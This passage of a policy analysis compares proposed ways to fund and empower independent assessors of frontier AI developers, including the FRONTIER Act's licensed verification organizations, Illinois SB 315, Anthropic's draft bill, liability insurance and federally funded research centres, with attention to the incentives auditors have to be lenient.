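The bill would require a "large frontier developer" to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The term covers developers that have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount could depend on the findings. The developer and auditor also could not have a financial interest in each other.

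The rule on financial interests would affect some of today's evaluators. Meta couldn't hire Scale AI as an auditor, because Meta owns 49% of it. Epoch AI might have to sell some of its AI shares before it audited a listed developer. But if Thrive Capital invested in both Irregular and OpenAI, Irregular could apparently still audit OpenAI, since neither company would own part of the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a large contract for other services would count.

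A company could comply fully with a weak framework, so the bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements.

The bill would require a second kind of review for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

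In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, compares independent verification to a crash test. The comparison is a little generous to the FRONTIER Act, under which each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. Two IVOs could therefore test the same model quite differently.

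The bill gives IVOs much stronger rights than most evaluators have now:

- Developers must give an IVO timely access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. Refusing could cost up to $1 million a day.
- The IVO reports at least every six months, and the government receives each report at the same time as the developer.
- The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and justify what it removed. Officials can ask the Commerce Department to review redactions that seem too broad.
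- An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.

A critical report wouldn't block a release by itself, and the six-month schedule isn't tied to releases. A developer could therefore launch a model between reports, though the government could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change.

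### Who would pay an IVO

The bill requires very large developers to "retain" an IVO but doesn't specify how the IVO gets paid. The bill's bans on result-based payment and financial interests appear in the section on compliance audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write separate conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, which would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. It's hard to see how an IVO funded entirely by three AI companies could pass a strict version of that test, even though the bill makes those companies its natural customers.

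Licensing gives an IVO a reason to be honest, because the government can revoke its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. An IVO keeps its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer failed to act. This sensible exception rewards IVOs for documenting problems.

Whether it would outweigh the wish to keep a client depends on how often the government catches lenient assessors. Suppose an IVO has n clients that pay equal fees. A strict report has a probability s of losing it one client, and a lenient report has a probability q of losing it its licence, and therefore all n clients. Leniency pays when:

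s > q·n

If an IVO had four clients and a 5% chance of losing its licence for being lenient with one of them, it would gain financially from leniency whenever strictness had more than a 20% chance of driving that client away. With only one client, that threshold falls to 5%. Licensing therefore works best on IVOs with several clients, but few companies are large enough to need an IVO.

The government could raise q by checking more often. The bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineers in the Gujarat experiment repeated auditors' readings. But it doesn't require this for a set share of reports, and the checks would cost money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that a June draft of the legislation gave CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its current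 yearly budget. That sum doesn't appear in the sponsors' summary of the July bill.

The bill would make an IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is reasonable, since no small nonprofit could pay for a billion-dollar disaster and few would apply for a licence if they were liable for one. But under the bill, the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

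The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent IVOs are and how to protect that independence. A report could show, for example, that two IVOs depended on the same developer for most of their income. Congress would still have to pass a law, or the Under Secretary would have to issue a rule, to fix the problem.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after July 23, when Obernolte introduced the bill and the House referred it to two committees.

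### Illinois and Anthropic's draft

Illinois became the first state to require annual audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the audits start in January 2028.

The payment rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are almost identical to the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits. The developer hires and may pay the auditor, payment can't depend on the results, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. Auditors need experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, but they don't need a licence. They check whether the developer complies with the law and don't have to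 test the model themselves.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms will qualify as auditors at first. Accountants may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. A shortage could help auditors resist pressure, because a developer that dismissed one might struggle to find another. It could also leave several developers relying on the same firm, whose mistakes could then affect all of them.

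The penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would allow up to $1 million for every day a violation continued.

The Illinois audits may never begin, because the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on third-party audits of catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law among them. Replacing that law with federal audits and licensed IVOs would probably strengthen oversight, but replacing it with Anthropic's draft bill might not.

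Politico published that draft on October 16. It would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. As in the other two texts, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

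The biggest difference is that evaluators could certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft has no licensing and does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In the formula above, q would be close to zero, so almost any risk of losing a client would favour leniency.

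Even an honest warning would carry less weight under the draft, because the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim does say the draft has good provisions on company security and on risks from AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has since told lawmakers it will rewrite the wording on state laws, which it described as "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the text with only a few congressional offices and that the text omitted some measures the company would eventually like to see in law (statement reproduced in *Anthropic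 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, 2026). No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Another version of the IVO model is voluntary. Ball (2025) proposed that government authorise private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

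AI Frontiers describes how states have taken up the idea. California's SB 813 would have protected developers that met an accredited private body's standards, but it failed this session. Connecticut has passed a law for a multiyear pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia is studying the model.

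Legal protection gives developers a reason to cooperate even where no law requires it, and they might offer good access in return. But the protection also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, because a developer facing billions of dollars in possible claims could save far more from an easy pass than it would pay in fees. Connecticut's weaker protection reduces both the temptation to seek an easy pass and the incentive to take part.

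### Insurance

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to letting developers hire their own assessors. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would decide what assessment it needed before offering cover. The insurer would want an accurate report because a danger the assessor missed would cost it money.

Insurers already influence safety in other industries. The Institute for Law & AI notes that they want to reduce risks so they can offer cheaper cover and limit their own losses, and that car insurers use safety training and devices that monitor driving. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies grew out of an association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

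Compulsory insurance could also solve the access problem. If a developer refused to give an assessor access, the insurer could refuse cover, and the developer couldn't legally release the model without insurance. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that attracted customers with careless assessments would risk its own capital.

The premium is hard to work out. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover. If the chance of a covered catastrophe is 1% a year, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year, and it would gain from a $1 million assessment that cut the risk by more than a tenth. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $1 million, and the same assessment would break even only if it removed the risk completely.

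An insurer couldn't soon learn from experience which estimate was right. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 95%. A decade without a catastrophe would be likely in either case, so the insurer would have to rely heavily on the judgement of evaluators, whose methods are still immature.

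The policy limit also caps an insurer's loss. If a catastrophe did $100 billion of damage, the insurer in this example would lose $1 billion, so it would have far less interest than the public in preventing one. A flaw shared by several models could produce many large claims at once, and an insurer would need a lot of spare capital to survive them.

Insurers are already cautious about ordinary AI mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission to limit their liability for errors by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It also says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good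 way to verify customers' security. Insurers might likewise charge developers more without learning how to make them safer.

If no insurer offered cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, and the government would face pressure to provide cover itself. Trout (2024) suggests that the government do this from the start. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a government programme that covered disasters and charged each developer according to its risk. This would remove the need for private insurers, but the government would need evaluators to estimate the risk, and developers would lobby over the price. Trout also concedes that governments, like companies, couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's existence.

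Investors could provide some of the capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but make them bear the loss if a disaster happens. Investors would have good reason to demand a credible assessment before buying, though they would face the same lack of data as insurers.

All these schemes depend on who is legally responsible for the damage. An insurer pays nothing if victims can't successfully sue the developer. Koivula and Tlaie therefore call for strong liability laws to accompany insurance. By contrast, Ball's proposal would rule out some lawsuits, giving insurers less reason to demand a thorough assessment.

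### Federally funded research centres

Research centres that work for the US government could assess models without taking developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Defense Department appoint some of them as outside assessors for the classified cyber testing that the June executive order set up. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

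These centres already have technical staff, secure buildings and Defense Department contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they couldn't easily build a business around serving developers. The centres would provide the technical assessment, and federal agencies would make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

The Federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres are already under contract. That is probably true for buildings and clearances, but specialists in frontier AI are harder to find, and a centre that moved its best people to this work would have to take them off other projects.

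Public funding would make evaluators dependent on the government instead of developers. The proposal is partly meant to provide a check on the NSA, but the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and pay for much of their other work. A centre might therefore hesitate to tell the department that one of its agencies had made a mistake.

The centres would have no new right of access either, and developers could stop taking part if the extra assessment made the testing slower or more critical.

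### Comparing the designs

The table sets out how each design handles payment, choice and access.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What secures access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | AI companies, through the fund | The fund | Agreement with each company | Companies can stop paying or refuse access |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Federal law | Checks the developer against its own framework |
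| FRONTIER Act IVO | Presumably the developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal law | IVOs compete for a few large clients |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | State law | Unlicensed auditors, and Congress may override the law |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer | Developer | Federal law | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Certification for legal protection | Usually the developer | Developer, from approved bodies | Developer's wish for protection | Makes a lenient certificate more valuable |
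| Compulsory insurance | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | No release without cover | Too little data to price catastrophes |
| Government disaster cover | Developer, through a risk-based charge | Presumably the government | Compulsory membership | The government has to estimate the risk |
| Federally funded research centres | Taxpayers | Defense Department | Developer's agreement | Centres depend on the department they would check |

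The FRONTIER Act compels access, which the pooled fund can't do, but unlike the fund it leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer. Congress could combine the two proposals by having the Under Secretary assign each developer a licensed IVO and pay it from a compulsory levy. The bill already lets the Under Secretary collect fees from developers to cover registration costs, so a second fee wouldn't require an entirely new system. Even at $10 million a year for each of ten developers, the assessments would cost $100 million, a little over a quarter of the most the 0.05% levy could raise.

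This combination would give the government more control. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licensed, assigned and paid the IVOs, and the current administration has already stopped CAISI from publishing its findings. A developer with influence in the White House might prefer that system to one in which it had to win over an assessor directly. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fees in advance, keeping the bill's deadline for publishing reports and requiring random assignment once there were enough qualified IVOs.
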